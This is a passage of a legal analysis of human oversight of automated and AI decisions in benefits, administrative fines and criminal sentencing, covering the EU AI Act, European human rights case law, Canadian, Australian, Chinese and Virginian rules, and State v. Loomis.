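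The Constitutional Council upheld this scheme in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC) but held that an authority may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies, unless the authority controls and validates those revisions.

This is not a ban on machine learning, though people sometimes read it as one. Many models learn from past data and are then fixed, so they do not change their rules while in use. Such a model may still fail the other condition if nobody at the authority can explain its results in detail. The Council requires people to validate the revised rules in advance, which is a form of supervision, but it does not require an official to approve each decision.

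### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire on matters such as the people affected, the data and how long the effects last. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. The directive has no test for whether the official has discretion.

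At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. A human must make the final decision at level III, where effects are high and hard to reverse, and at level IV, where they are very high and irreversible.

Tying the human role to a score is clearer than a general call for oversight, but it makes that role depend on how the score is calculated. The questionnaire gives credit for safeguards, so a system slightly above the boundary between levels II and III can fall below it, and no longer require a human decision, if the department documents enough safeguards. That may be reasonable where a safeguard reduces errors, but consultation and paperwork do not enable anyone to stop a wrong refusal.

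### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act adds rules for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its most important entry for administrative decisions covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system is not high-risk merely because a public authority uses it. Software for licensing newspaper kiosks, for example, is not listed.

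Article 14 is about design and binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
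- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a separate right to an explanation. An office that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

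### Does the Act ban full automation?

Some scholars conclude from Article 14 that the Act bans full automation of high-risk decisions. The labels used for human oversight can lead readers to this conclusion. For example, Ponce Solé, commenting on the draft in 2023, put Article 14 under the heading "human in the loop", which would strictly mean approval.

The enacted text of the Act does not support a requirement that a person approve every decision. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system while it is in use, but it does not make each result depend on a person's action. Article 26 refers to systems that make decisions or assist in making them, and Annex III refers to systems intended to grant or revoke benefits. This wording would be odd if the Act reserved such decisions for people.

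Article 14(5) is the best evidence that the AI Act does not generally require human approval, because it requires approval for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Covilla reaches a similar view on discretionary decisions, arguing that the Act neither specifically regulates nor prohibits them.

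But the scholars who see a ban are right about systems in which nobody can intervene while the software decides. Nobody can then override a result or stop the process, so the oversight is not effective. The Act therefore rules out this human-out-of-the-loop arrangement for high-risk systems, but permits both approval and supervision. A yearly audit would surely fall short if the auditors could change nothing. It is less certain that a supervisor must be able to stop a decision before it takes effect, because the power to "reverse" an output can also cover correction afterwards. If someone depends on the payment for food, I expect a court would find late correction a poor form of effective oversight.

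Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes supervision before, during and after the algorithm runs. Her "ex-post" model is approval, although she calls it supervision, because a person reviews the output before issuing the final decision.

An automated decision that complies with the AI Act can still be unlawful. The GDPR still applies, so a solely automated refusal needs a law that authorises it. National rules that require a human decision also still apply.

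### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of either article, and it provided for European Commission guidelines on how to apply them.

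The Act applies to systems already on the market or in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model came onto the market, even if a particular office bought its copy later.

If a company first sells a benefits tool in March 2027, an office that buys the unchanged tool in 2029 has until August 2030 to comply. If the company significantly redesigns the tool in 2028, the full duties apply at once. An office that buys a new tool in January 2028 has no grace period. A public body should therefore ask its supplier for the date of the first sale and a record of design changes, and write both into the contract.

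The amending regulation also relaxed the general duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. However, Article 26 still requires anyone put in charge of a high-risk system to be competent and trained.

### The case for a reserve of humanity

Several of these laws treat discretion as a reason to keep a person involved in the decision. Ponce Solé, a Spanish administrative lawyer, defends this as a general principle, which he calls the "reserve of humanity". He argues that software may support an official who makes a discretionary decision but should not make the decision on its own, even if it is technically able to.

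He distinguishes two kinds of software. Rule-based programs deduce results from rules written in advance. If an office uses one to exercise a discretionary power, it has decided every case beforehand. Administrative law generally forbids authorities from *fettering* their discretion, which means binding themselves so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases.

Statistical systems, which infer patterns from past data, avoid this objection but face two others. In his view, they can at most imitate empathy, and they cannot reason by *abduction*, which means forming a hypothesis to explain an observation. For example, an official who sees that a student has stopped attending lectures might wonder whether she is ill, and ask.

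The right to be heard is also an obstacle to both kinds of software. Someone facing an adverse decision is entitled to give her side before it is made, and he thinks a person must listen to it. He would allow exceptions only under an Act of parliament ("no automation without representation").

These arguments vary in strength. The claim about abduction is weaker than it once was, since current language models readily generate explanations for unexpected facts and follow-up questions. Fettering is a good objection to a fixed formula but a weaker one to a model that takes the whole file as input. Empathy is harder to assess. A claimant may care more about whether anyone noticed her circumstances than about what the decision-maker feels, and a tired official can also fail to notice them.

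I think the argument that holds up best is about who received the power. When a legislature writes that an authority "may" help people in hardship, it leaves part of the decision open and trusts accountable officials to complete it. If the authority hands that part to a model, it may be impossible to identify who weighed the competing interests. Better software does not remove this problem. But a parliament could agree to the transfer, which is why his exception for legislation matters so much.

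### The reply that AI can serve discretion

Covilla answers that discretion covers very different tasks, and some of them need neither empathy nor an understanding of causes. In his main example, a health authority must decide which fruit seller to inspect. Officials choose based on habit, past problems or a hunch. A model trained on earlier inspections can choose at least as sensibly, and choosing one shop over another does not affect the owner's rights.

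He then argues that AI should not decide alone if the result could harm the rights of the person concerned, so it may choose which shop to inspect but may not impose the sanction. He would also confine it to technical assessments and keep it away from decisions that could undermine important policy goals. In public procurement, it could propose award criteria based on earlier tenders, but people should decide what to buy and how much to spend. He also wants a human to decide any challenge to the result. The European Parliament proposed such a rule for the AI Act, but the final text does not include it.

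With these limits, the two positions are closer than they look. They differ on internal and preliminary choices, such as the order of inspections, but under both, a human would still decide whether to refuse a discretionary payment that someone needs.

Software that can only grant claims is a harder case. If it grants the obvious hardship claims and passes the rest to an official, it refuses no one, and Covilla's first limit seems to be met. But if the amount is discretionary, a grant of €300 to someone who asked for €900 is also a refusal of €600, so the software would have to be limited to granting claims in full. Even then, if the budget is fixed, its grants in March could leave no money for people whose claims reach an official in November.

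### A student grant and a hardship payment

Suppose a public office runs two schemes. The first is a student grant of €6,000 a year, less 40 cents for every euro of parental income above €30,000, so a student whose parents earned €38,000 last year receives €2,800. The second is a hardship fund, from which the office "may" pay a student in exceptional difficulty whatever amount it considers reasonable.

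| Rule | Formula grant | Hardship payment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Automation possible if a law permits it | A person decides |
| Germany, Social Code | Automation possible unless the case calls for an official | An official will usually have to handle it |
| Austria, general rule before the proposed reform | A person approves | A person approves |
| Italy | Rule-based software possible, with a human able to refute the result | If the office uses AI, it may only support a person |
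| France | Automation possible with notice and an explanation | No automation if the software uses health data; otherwise difficult to explain |
| Canada, if the scheme were federal | Probably level I or II: automation possible | Probably level III: a person decides |
| EU AI Act | Probably does not apply to a plain calculator | Probably high-risk if AI evaluates eligibility: approval or supervision |

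The scheme that is easiest to automate is also the one the AI Act regulates least. A program that subtracts 40 per cent of a figure only executes a rule written by people, so it is probably not AI. If the office adds a model that estimates missing incomes, the system may count as AI, and the office should classify it again.

The formula still leaves some judgments to make. Conticelli discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, based on events in the Netherlands, who applies for a pandemic bonus on an online platform. The platform displays a message that she is ineligible, without giving reasons or letting her correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the office, she learns that the message was a formal refusal. She may only have made a typing error. A student could lose her grant in the same way, so the platform should let her correct her answers before any refusal becomes final, and should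 send disputed facts to an official.

Conticelli also points out that a limited budget can constrain an apparently mechanical scheme. If the money covers only 8,000 of 10,000 eligible students, the formula doesn't determine whether to pay the earliest applicants, the poorest, or everyone a little less. The office needs a rule with proper legal authority, and shouldn't leave the choice to whoever programs the queue.

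### Using the risk matrix

Where the law allows a choice between approval and supervision, the office can start with the probability-severity matrix in Singapore's Model Framework. The matrix rates both the probability and the severity of harm from a decision as high or low. The framework also mentions whether the harm is reversible and whether a human can feasibly take part. The matrix does not determine the answer, and a statute that requires a human decision still applies even when the rating is low.

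Supervision suits the grant if the income figures come straight from the tax authority, because harm in any one case is then unlikely. The harm would also be moderate, because an underpayment may cost a student some weeks' rent, but the office can usually pay her the difference later. The office could issue ordinary awards by default and use approval for unusual results, such as a grant that has fallen by more than half since last year, holding them until an official has looked at them.

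Applying the matrix to single decisions can hide the main danger of a formula, which is that one mistake can affect many cases. If faulty records affect one grant in 200, the office makes 50 errors in 10,000 awards. But if a programmer types 45 per cent instead of 40, every student with parental income above the threshold who still qualifies for a grant gets too little. An official who approved the letters one by one might not notice, because each would match the software's calculation. Comparing the program's results with a few dozen grants worked out by hand would expose the mistake before any letters were sent. Approval is therefore not always safer, even where there are enough staff for it.

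The hardship payment scores high on both scales. One applicant might be a student who is estranged from her parents and will be evicted on Friday. The office's data list her parents' income as €90,000 a year, so software that relies on those data will probably underestimate her need. She could lose her home as a result, and a payment three weeks later wouldn't get it back. An official should decide her claim after hearing from her. Software can check whether the documents are complete, move urgent claims to the top and draft a letter once the official has decided.

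Approval has a drawback here too, because it can delay decisions. If 300 students apply each week and each claim takes 20 minutes, the office needs 100 hours a week, or nearly three full-time officials. With only one official, the queue grows every week and students lose their homes while they wait. Singapore's framework allows an organisation to consider feasibility, but an office that the law requires to decide through a person cannot use its own understaffing as an excuse for not doing so.

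A better answer is to divide the payment. The legislature could entitle any student with a court eviction date in the next 14 days to a fixed advance of €200. Under human supervision, software could check the date against the court's records and pay the advance within the hour. The official would decide on the rest of the payment.

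## Fines and other penalties imposed by administrative bodies

Suppose the student grants office learns that a student hid part of her parents' income. It reclaims the €2,800 it paid her and adds a surcharge of 10 per cent, or €280. The repayment only returns money she was never owed, but the surcharge punishes her. In Europe, such a punishment can give her the fair-trial rights of someone accused of a crime, even if national law treats the matter as administrative.

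Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a "criminal charge" the presumption of innocence, time to prepare a defence, and the right to question witnesses. An office therefore needs to know whether a penalty amounts to such a charge before it automates the penalty.

### The Engel criteria

The European Court of Human Rights does not simply accept a state's own label. It applies three criteria named after its 1976 judgment in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands*. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry prepares, explains them:

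1. How does national law classify the offence? If it says "criminal", that settles the matter. If it says anything else, the Court looks further.
2. What is the nature of the offence? Among other things, the Court considers whether the rule applies to people generally or only to a specific group, and whether its purpose is to punish or deter.
3. How severe is the penalty? The Court looks at the maximum that the law allows.

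The nature of the offence matters more than its label in national law. Either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can make a charge criminal, and if neither gives a clear answer alone, the Court may consider them together. An offence that is criminal by nature therefore falls under Article 6 even if the fine is small. Otherwise, a state could avoid the fair-trial rules by renaming its minor crimes.

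Traffic fines, penalty points, tax surcharges and fines for not declaring employment to the social security authorities can all be criminal charges in this sense. An ordinary tax assessment is not a criminal charge, and the European Court of Human Rights has treated interest on late tax payments differently from a punitive surcharge. In *Mereghetti*, the Court found that an administrative fine was criminal because it was meant to deter and punish, and that the maximum possible fine of €5 million confirmed this.

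The student's surcharge would very probably count as a criminal charge too, since its purpose is to deter dishonest applications. The demand for €2,800 would not be one merely because it appears in the same letter. But a court may have to examine the income calculation to judge the surcharge, so the office should be able to justify both.

### Jussila and the "hard core" of criminal law

*Jussila v. Finland*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2006, concerned a similar sum. After finding errors in a man's value added tax returns, the Finnish authorities imposed a 10 per cent surcharge of €308.80. He asked for an oral hearing to question the tax inspector and present his own expert. The administrative court obtained written statements from both but refused the hearing as manifestly unnecessary.

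The European Court of Human Rights held by 13 votes to four that the tax surcharge was a criminal charge despite the small amount. But it found by 14 votes to three that the refusal of a hearing had not breached Article 6. The Court reasoned that criminal charges vary in weight and that tax surcharges "differ from the hard core of criminal law", so the guarantees of Article 6 do not necessarily apply to them in full.

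| | Hard core of criminal law | Lesser penalties |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Generally by a court that fully meets Article 6 | An administrative body may decide if a court can fully review the result |
| Oral hearing | Generally required at first instance | May be unnecessary if the written material can settle the case fairly |
| General fairness and presumption of innocence | Required | Required |

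The European Court of Human Rights did not list the offences in the hard core of criminal law. It referred to the traditional categories of criminal law and to the stigma a charge carries. In a dissent, Judge Loucaides found it difficult to distinguish between criminal cases in this way when a fair trial was at stake. His objection has some force, because stigma is hard to measure and a large administrative fine can hurt more than a minor conviction. But without some such distinction, every contested surcharge might need a full trial, even those that depend only on arithmetic.

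### Can a later hearing make up for an automated decision?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights probably allows an AI system to impose lesser penalties without human approval. An administrative authority that imposes such penalties need not be independent and impartial in the way a court must be, as long as the person punished can take the decision to a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning one that can overturn it on any question of fact or law. The cases that established this rule were not about AI, but if the body that decides first need not be a court, it is hard to see why Article 6 would require it to be a person.

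An automated fine must comply with the GDPR and any national rule that requires a human decision. For offences in the hard core of criminal law, a later hearing is generally not enough, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a proper court from the start.

The later hearing must also allow the evidence to be tested. In *Case of Türkmen v. Türkiye* (European Court of Human Rights, 2026), the authorities had fined the owner of an Ankara liquor store 50,000 lira, then about €15,000, for selling four bottles of beer after hours. The only evidence was what police officers reported seeing. The owner said that his shop had been closed and that the report lacked the alleged buyer's signature. One court rejected his challenge without a hearing, and the law prevented the next court from holding one. The European Court found a violation because the courts could not properly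 determine the disputed facts without hearing the evidence directly.

The judgment contrasts this with *Uros Suhadolc v Slovenia* (2011), an earlier European Court of Human Rights case about evidence from instruments. A police laser had recorded a driver at 76 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and a breath test had shown alcohol. He denied both offences and argued, among other things, that his vehicle could not reach that speed. The Court nevertheless regarded the devices as an objective method, which made an oral hearing less important.

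AI evidence is hard to place on either side of this line. A camera records an image much as a laser records a speed, but software that labels a dark object "phone" is interpreting the image. If the driver says it was a wallet, the dispute looks more like the one about the beer. A judge can at least look at the photograph, but a fraud score gives her nothing comparable to examine, so it would be a mistake to treat the score as an objective measurement.

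Procedural rules can also deprive people of a hearing they have a right to. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that France may require a deposit before someone challenges a speeding fine. But it found a violation when officials wrongly rejected a challenge as inadmissible and then treated the driver's deposit as payment of the fine, which closed the case before a court considered it. In another French case, an official who was supposed to check only admissibility decided the merits himself. Software that screens objections for missing documents could cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

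A court can correct a wrong penalty only if someone challenges it. Suppose a grants office issues 1,000 automatic surcharges, 30 of them wrong, and one in ten of the wrongly punished students goes to court. Even if the court decides every case correctly, it corrects three surcharges and 27 remain. Many students will reasonably decide that a €280 surcharge isn't worth a lawsuit. A check before the notice goes out therefore protects people who would never go to court.

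### From photograph to fine in Queensland

The Australian state of Queensland uses such a check for drivers who hold phones or do not wear seatbelts properly. The European Convention does not apply there, but the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives figures for the main stages of the process in 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share removed at this stage |
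|---|---:|---:|
| AI assesses images | 208.4 million assessments | 98.7% |
| Vendor's staff check what the AI selects | 2.7 million assessments | 94.9% |
| Revenue office checks what the vendor refers | 137,000 potential offences | 16.8% |
| Revenue office issues fines | 114,000 fines | – |

Nine portable cameras and 12 fixed lanes supply the images. The software can assess one image for both phone and seatbelt offences, so the 208.4 million assessments do not represent 208.4 million drivers.

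The AI software discards almost everything it screens. A mistake at this stage usually lets an offender go, which does that driver no injustice. Mistakes could still make enforcement uneven, for example if the software recognised phones less reliably in some types of vehicle. The transport department audits the AI's results against human assessments every week.

**Human check.** Staff at the company that owns and runs the AI first review images cropped to protect people's identities. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review each potential offence the company refers. A fine goes out only after they decide to issue it, so this is an approval arrangement.

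Only about one in 24 of the assessments the AI selects leads to a fine, because the human reviewers together remove the rest. Without their review, the same AI settings could have produced up to 2.7 million accusations.

In a system designed to work alone, the share of the AI's accusations that are false could be lower than 96 per cent. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the high number of reviews lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. If nobody checked the results, a sensible operator would make the software more selective and accept that it missed more offences.

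The revenue office's figure is more informative about the quality of the human check. Its staff dropped roughly 23,000 cases that someone at the vendor had already judged worth referring. They evidently did not approve every case they received, and it was useful for a public authority to repeat the check rather than rely on the company that supplied the AI. But the figures do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. They are rounded, and the total includes fines that the authority later withdrew. To estimate the remaining errors, an auditor would need independent reviewers to examine a sample of issued fines without knowing the earlier result.

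Human approval suits this work because each case involves a narrow question about a picture. If a vendor employee needed ten seconds per assessment, 2.7 million assessments would take 7,500 hours a year. That is the work of four or five full-time employees, which is affordable for a state-wide programme.

**Notice and objection.** CarExpert's *Privacy concerns raised over unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines* gives the penalty for using a phone while driving as A$1,209 and four demerit points from July 2025. A driver who thinks the fine is wrong can contest it in court. The picture may show an unfastened seatbelt but not a medical exemption, so a fine can be unjustified even when the image is read correctly. An authority should therefore send the driver the picture and let her explain before she has to go to court.

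The auditors also found that the transport department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment of the programme. Reviewing individual pictures carefully does not answer wider questions about privacy or fairness.

### China's rule on electronic evidence

Queensland chose to check every potential offence. In China, Article 41 of the Administrative Punishment Law, as revised in 2021, allows electronic records to be used as evidence only if they have been checked. Zußner and Wang (2026) describe two separate safeguards in *Case 5*, a comparative study based on an imaginary tax dispute.

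Before an authority relies on electronic monitoring, the equipment must undergo legal and technical review. It must meet the relevant standards, stand in a reasonable place and have clear signs. The authority must also review whether each record is true, clear, complete and accurate. It may not use a record as evidence for a penalty if the record fails this review or nobody has reviewed it.

This rule is better than a general call for human oversight because it specifies what happens if the authority skips the check. Without the evidence, the fine may be overturned. The rule also places the duty on the authority. If Queensland had the same rule, the vendor's check alone would probably not satisfy it, but the revenue office's review could.

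Wang goes further and concludes that Chinese law does not allow burdensome decisions to rest on technology without human oversight. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, likewise describes an express prohibition. This prohibition is broader than the wording of Article 41 as the study reports it. Article 41 regulates evidence, and an official could confirm that a photograph is clear and accurate without considering whether the driver had an excuse.

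Wang also applies the article by analogy to software that looks for tax fraud. The analogy works for a copied invoice or a recorded bank transfer, which an official can compare with the original. It works less well for a fraud score, since a score is an estimate and there may be no event to check it against. To check a score, the official would have to investigate the taxpayer's affairs, which is much more work than reviewing a record.

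### The cancellation that nobody decided

Officials were involved in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, but they answered only one of the two questions the law required. The framework applies to job seekers who receive income support and must attend appointments, search for work and complete other tasks. Those who repeatedly fail to meet these requirements can enter a "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the payment ends, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

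Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether there was an excuse and, if there was none, whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, an official might decide not to penalise someone who missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up that afternoon.

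The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the software still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Officials did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate, and the system had no step for doing so. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before the responsible department paused them in July 2024. After that pause, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a related provision.

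A four-week wait costs people who already have little money at least A$1,430 at 2025 rates, since the lowest rate the Ombudsman quotes is A$715.10 a fortnight. The same investigation cites a poverty line of A$978 a fortnight for a single adult.

Under the causal test of Baum and Laux, the official was in the loop, because no payment ended until she recorded her finding. She could also prevent the cancellation by accepting an excuse. But no person made the decision about the penalty itself. A designer should therefore list every judgment that the statute requires and identify the person who makes each one.

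Australian social security law lets the department's secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. This general power to automate did not solve the problem either, because neither a person nor a program had exercised the new discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that courts have not clearly settled whether a person must always exercise a discretion, and recommends that agencies get independent legal advice before automating one.

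The error lasted because the department believed the amendment only reflected existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers understood how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. Quality checks did not detect the mismatch. Someone might have found it with a simple test, by entering a case in which the job seeker had no excuse but cancellation was plainly inappropriate, and then trying to keep the payment going.

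The investigation came after a royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department (DEWR) promises to consider each job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness, before imposing any such penalty. It planned to remove automated decision-making "where required by law" during 2026.

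### Benefit fraud and tax fraud under the AI Act

In the EU, a public body that uses AI to look for fraud must also check whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act. The classification can differ between benefits and tax, because Annex III lists systems for deciding on essential benefits but has no equivalent entry for tax assessments or tax penalties.

The confusion comes from point 5(b) of the annex, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but excludes AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". De Bellis applies this exclusion to a hypothetical system that detects tax fraud, and concludes that the taxpayer has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act. Parona, who wrote the EU part of the study by Zußner and Wang, says that the system "arguably" falls within the exception. He cites point 5(d), but that point concerns emergency calls.

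Both readings appear too broad. The exclusion is part of the entry on creditworthiness, so it can remove a system only from that entry. A bank might rely on the exclusion for software that looks for forged payslips in loan applications. Recital 58 of the Act supports this narrower reading, since it refers to fraud in the offering of financial services. The exclusion is irrelevant to software that looks for undeclared income on tax returns, because that software does not assess creditworthiness.

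The result is the same for many tax systems, since no other entry covers them, but the question matters a great deal for benefits. If every fraud detector were exempt, an authority could use a fraud model to revoke someone's housing benefit without the safeguards for high-risk systems, even though the annex expressly lists systems for revoking and reclaiming benefits.

Under recital 59, AI specifically intended for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk AI for law enforcement. This supports leaving an ordinary tax audit system off the high-risk list. However, the recital does not mention benefits offices, and it does not cover tax authorities when they investigate crimes. A recital also only helps to interpret the Act and cannot create an exemption on its own.

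| Use of the system | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Reducing or reclaiming an essential benefit for suspected fraud | Yes |
| Ranking benefit recipients for a fraud check | Arguable; safer to assume yes |
| Selecting tax returns for an administrative audit | Probably not |
| Evaluating evidence in a criminal tax investigation | Possibly, under the law enforcement entry |
| Detecting fraud in loan applications | Not under the creditworthiness entry |

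It is unclear whether the Act's list covers software that ranks benefit recipients, because a supplier could argue that the software is used only to select whom to investigate, not to evaluate eligibility. The Act exempts some listed systems that merely prepare a human assessment, but never those that profile people. A model that scores claimants on their personal circumstances would normally be profiling them, so the exemption would not apply.

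The AI Act's classification of a tax system as administrative does not determine whether the penalty is criminal under the Engel criteria. A tax office may use software outside the high-risk list to prepare a surcharge, and the taxpayer will still have the protection of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

National rules of proof can limit the software further. In Germany, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in the comparative study, the tax authority can itself fine someone for recklessly withholding tax, while the criminal courts deal with intentional fraud. In both cases the authority must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a suspicion generated by an algorithm has no value as evidence. French law also puts the burden of proof on the authority for tax penalties. A tax office in either country may use a score to choose whose accounts to examine first, but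 an official then has to find the undeclared income in the accounts.

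## Criminal convictions and sentences

If the tax office believes that someone hid income on purpose, prosecutors may take over the case, and a criminal court then decides whether to convict. The case may belong to the hard core of criminal law, where a later hearing generally cannot make up for an automated punishment. A system that convicts by default while a person watches is therefore much harder to defend than one that issues surcharges.

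### What a conviction requires

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the accused is innocent until the prosecution has proved her guilt. Human supervision reverses this starting point, because the system's conviction stands unless the supervisor intervenes, even if the supervisor is absent and never reads the file. If human approval is required, the accused remains innocent until someone approves the conviction.

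The prosecution carries the burden of proof, which in many countries means that it must persuade a judge or jury beyond reasonable doubt. High accuracy across many cases does not meet this standard, because guilt must be proved in each one. Suppose software convicts 1,000 people and is right about 970 of them. It has convicted 30 innocent people, and if a judge examined only a sample of 50 cases, the prosecution has not persuaded a judge or jury in the other 950.

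A court must also judge what the defendant did. If 60 out of 100 people with a certain profile go on to commit a burglary, a probation service can use that figure to plan its staffing. But the figure does not show which 60 they will be, and it is no evidence that a defendant with that profile committed the burglary he is charged with.

A conviction or sentence has to come from an independent and impartial court. Approval by a police officer or a supplier's employee does not meet this requirement, however careful that person is. Even a judge's approval may not be enough if a justice ministry chose the model and set its threshold and the judge merely confirms the results, because the executive would then be deciding cases through the software.

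Finally, a court usually has to give reasons, and a supervisor has none for a conviction she never looked at. Juries are a partial exception to this requirement. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they need not explain a verdict if other safeguards, such as precise questions from the presiding judge, let the accused understand it.

Requiring human approval guarantees only that no one is convicted without a human act. The approver must also be a judge, examine the evidence, and sign only reasons that are her own. Supervision cannot provide these safeguards in the cases the supervisor leaves alone, even if she is a judge. If she reviewed every file before the conviction took effect, she would be doing a judge's work anyway, and convicting by default would only add convictions of people whose files she missed.

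### Four versions of a Virginia bill

Section 19.2-11.14 of the Virginia Code, in force since 1 July 2025, sets out the human role in criminal-case decisions, including those on pretrial detention, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation and parole. Lawmakers rewrote its central rule three times in under three months.

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) was strictest in its original version. It required a qualified person to review and approve an AI recommendation before anyone used it, and to record why they accepted, changed or rejected it. On 17 January, a House committee replaced this with a simpler rule that AI could inform a decision but could not be its sole basis. In February, a Senate committee added that the judicial officer, or whoever else the law puts in charge of the decision, must make it. Both chambers passed that wording as *HB 1642* (2025).

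The governor then sent the bill back with amendments. Both chambers accepted them unanimously on 2 April, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (The JCR, 2025). The JCR is the journal of the court reporters' association that had lobbied for the change.

| Version | Who must act | Limit on relying on AI | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January | A qualified person approves the AI output before its use | No sole reliance without documented oversight | The AI output and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it |
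| House committee, January | A human makes the final decision | AI may not be the sole basis | None |
| Senate committee, February | The responsible person decides | AI may not be the sole basis | None |
| Enacted | The responsible person decides, with human involvement | None | None |

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) prohibits making any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". In the enacted text, this requirement replaced the ban on AI as the sole basis for a decision. It adds little, because a decision that a judicial officer must make already involves a human.

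Section 19.2-11.14 restricts judges less than the ban it replaced. Suppose a judge at a bail hearing sees a risk score of eight out of ten, reads nothing else and orders detention. She would have violated the text that first passed, but she apparently complies with the enacted section because a human made the decision. Her order may still be unlawful under bail law or the constitutional right to due process.

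The section still rules out automatic decisions. If software released or detained people unless an officer objected, the officer would not have "made" the decisions she let pass. The enacted text therefore requires human approval, not just supervision, but it does not regulate how the responsible person decides.

A judge could have evaded Virginia's sole-basis rule by mentioning the charge along with the score, but the rule did at least let the defence ask what else the judge had relied on. The original bill would have put the answer in writing. The loss of that record of reasons, which the House committee removed in January, was probably more serious than the loss of the sole-basis rule.

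The right to object also became narrower. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) describes the governor's changes as removing the clause on challenges, but the enacted section still allows any objection "permitted by law" to a recommendation or prediction. It no longer mentions objections to the use of the tool itself, so a defendant has less support in the text for challenging the software than for disputing her score.

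WMRA (2025) reported that during the debate, the Republican Senate leader Ryan McDougle compared the technology to the film *Minority Report*, in which the authorities act on predictions and "not what the person actually did". The deleted sentence came closest to addressing his concern.

### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin's Supreme Court used the constitutional right to due process to limit reliance on AI in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from criminal records and an interview. It rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the assessment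 when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that the tool unfairly took his sex into account. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could verify the answers and public records used in the assessment, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also accepted that considering sex made the predictions more accurate.

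But the court set conditions on how judges use a score. A judge may consider it when deciding, for example, whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison or what conditions of supervision to impose. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. She also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely in the community. She must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

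The report to the judge must also include written warnings that the company did not develop COMPAS for sentencing and keeps the weighting of the factors secret. The warnings must also state that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minority offenders, and that such tools need regular monitoring and adjustment.

The duty to name independent grounds is the most useful of these conditions, because an appeal court can check it. It is much harder to check whether a judge only considered a score or let it determine the result. The trial judge in this case said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but nobody could test that, and a judge who has already seen a score may not know how much it influenced her. The warnings have a similar weakness, because they contain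 a general caution but no guidance on how far to discount the score. Only experiments with judges can show whether the warnings help.

*Loomis* also concerned only the sentence. Loomis had admitted the two offences, so the risk score played no part in establishing his guilt. Using a score to establish guilt would be far harder to justify, because a tendency to offend does not prove that someone committed a particular offence.

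### Police decisions and passenger data in the EU

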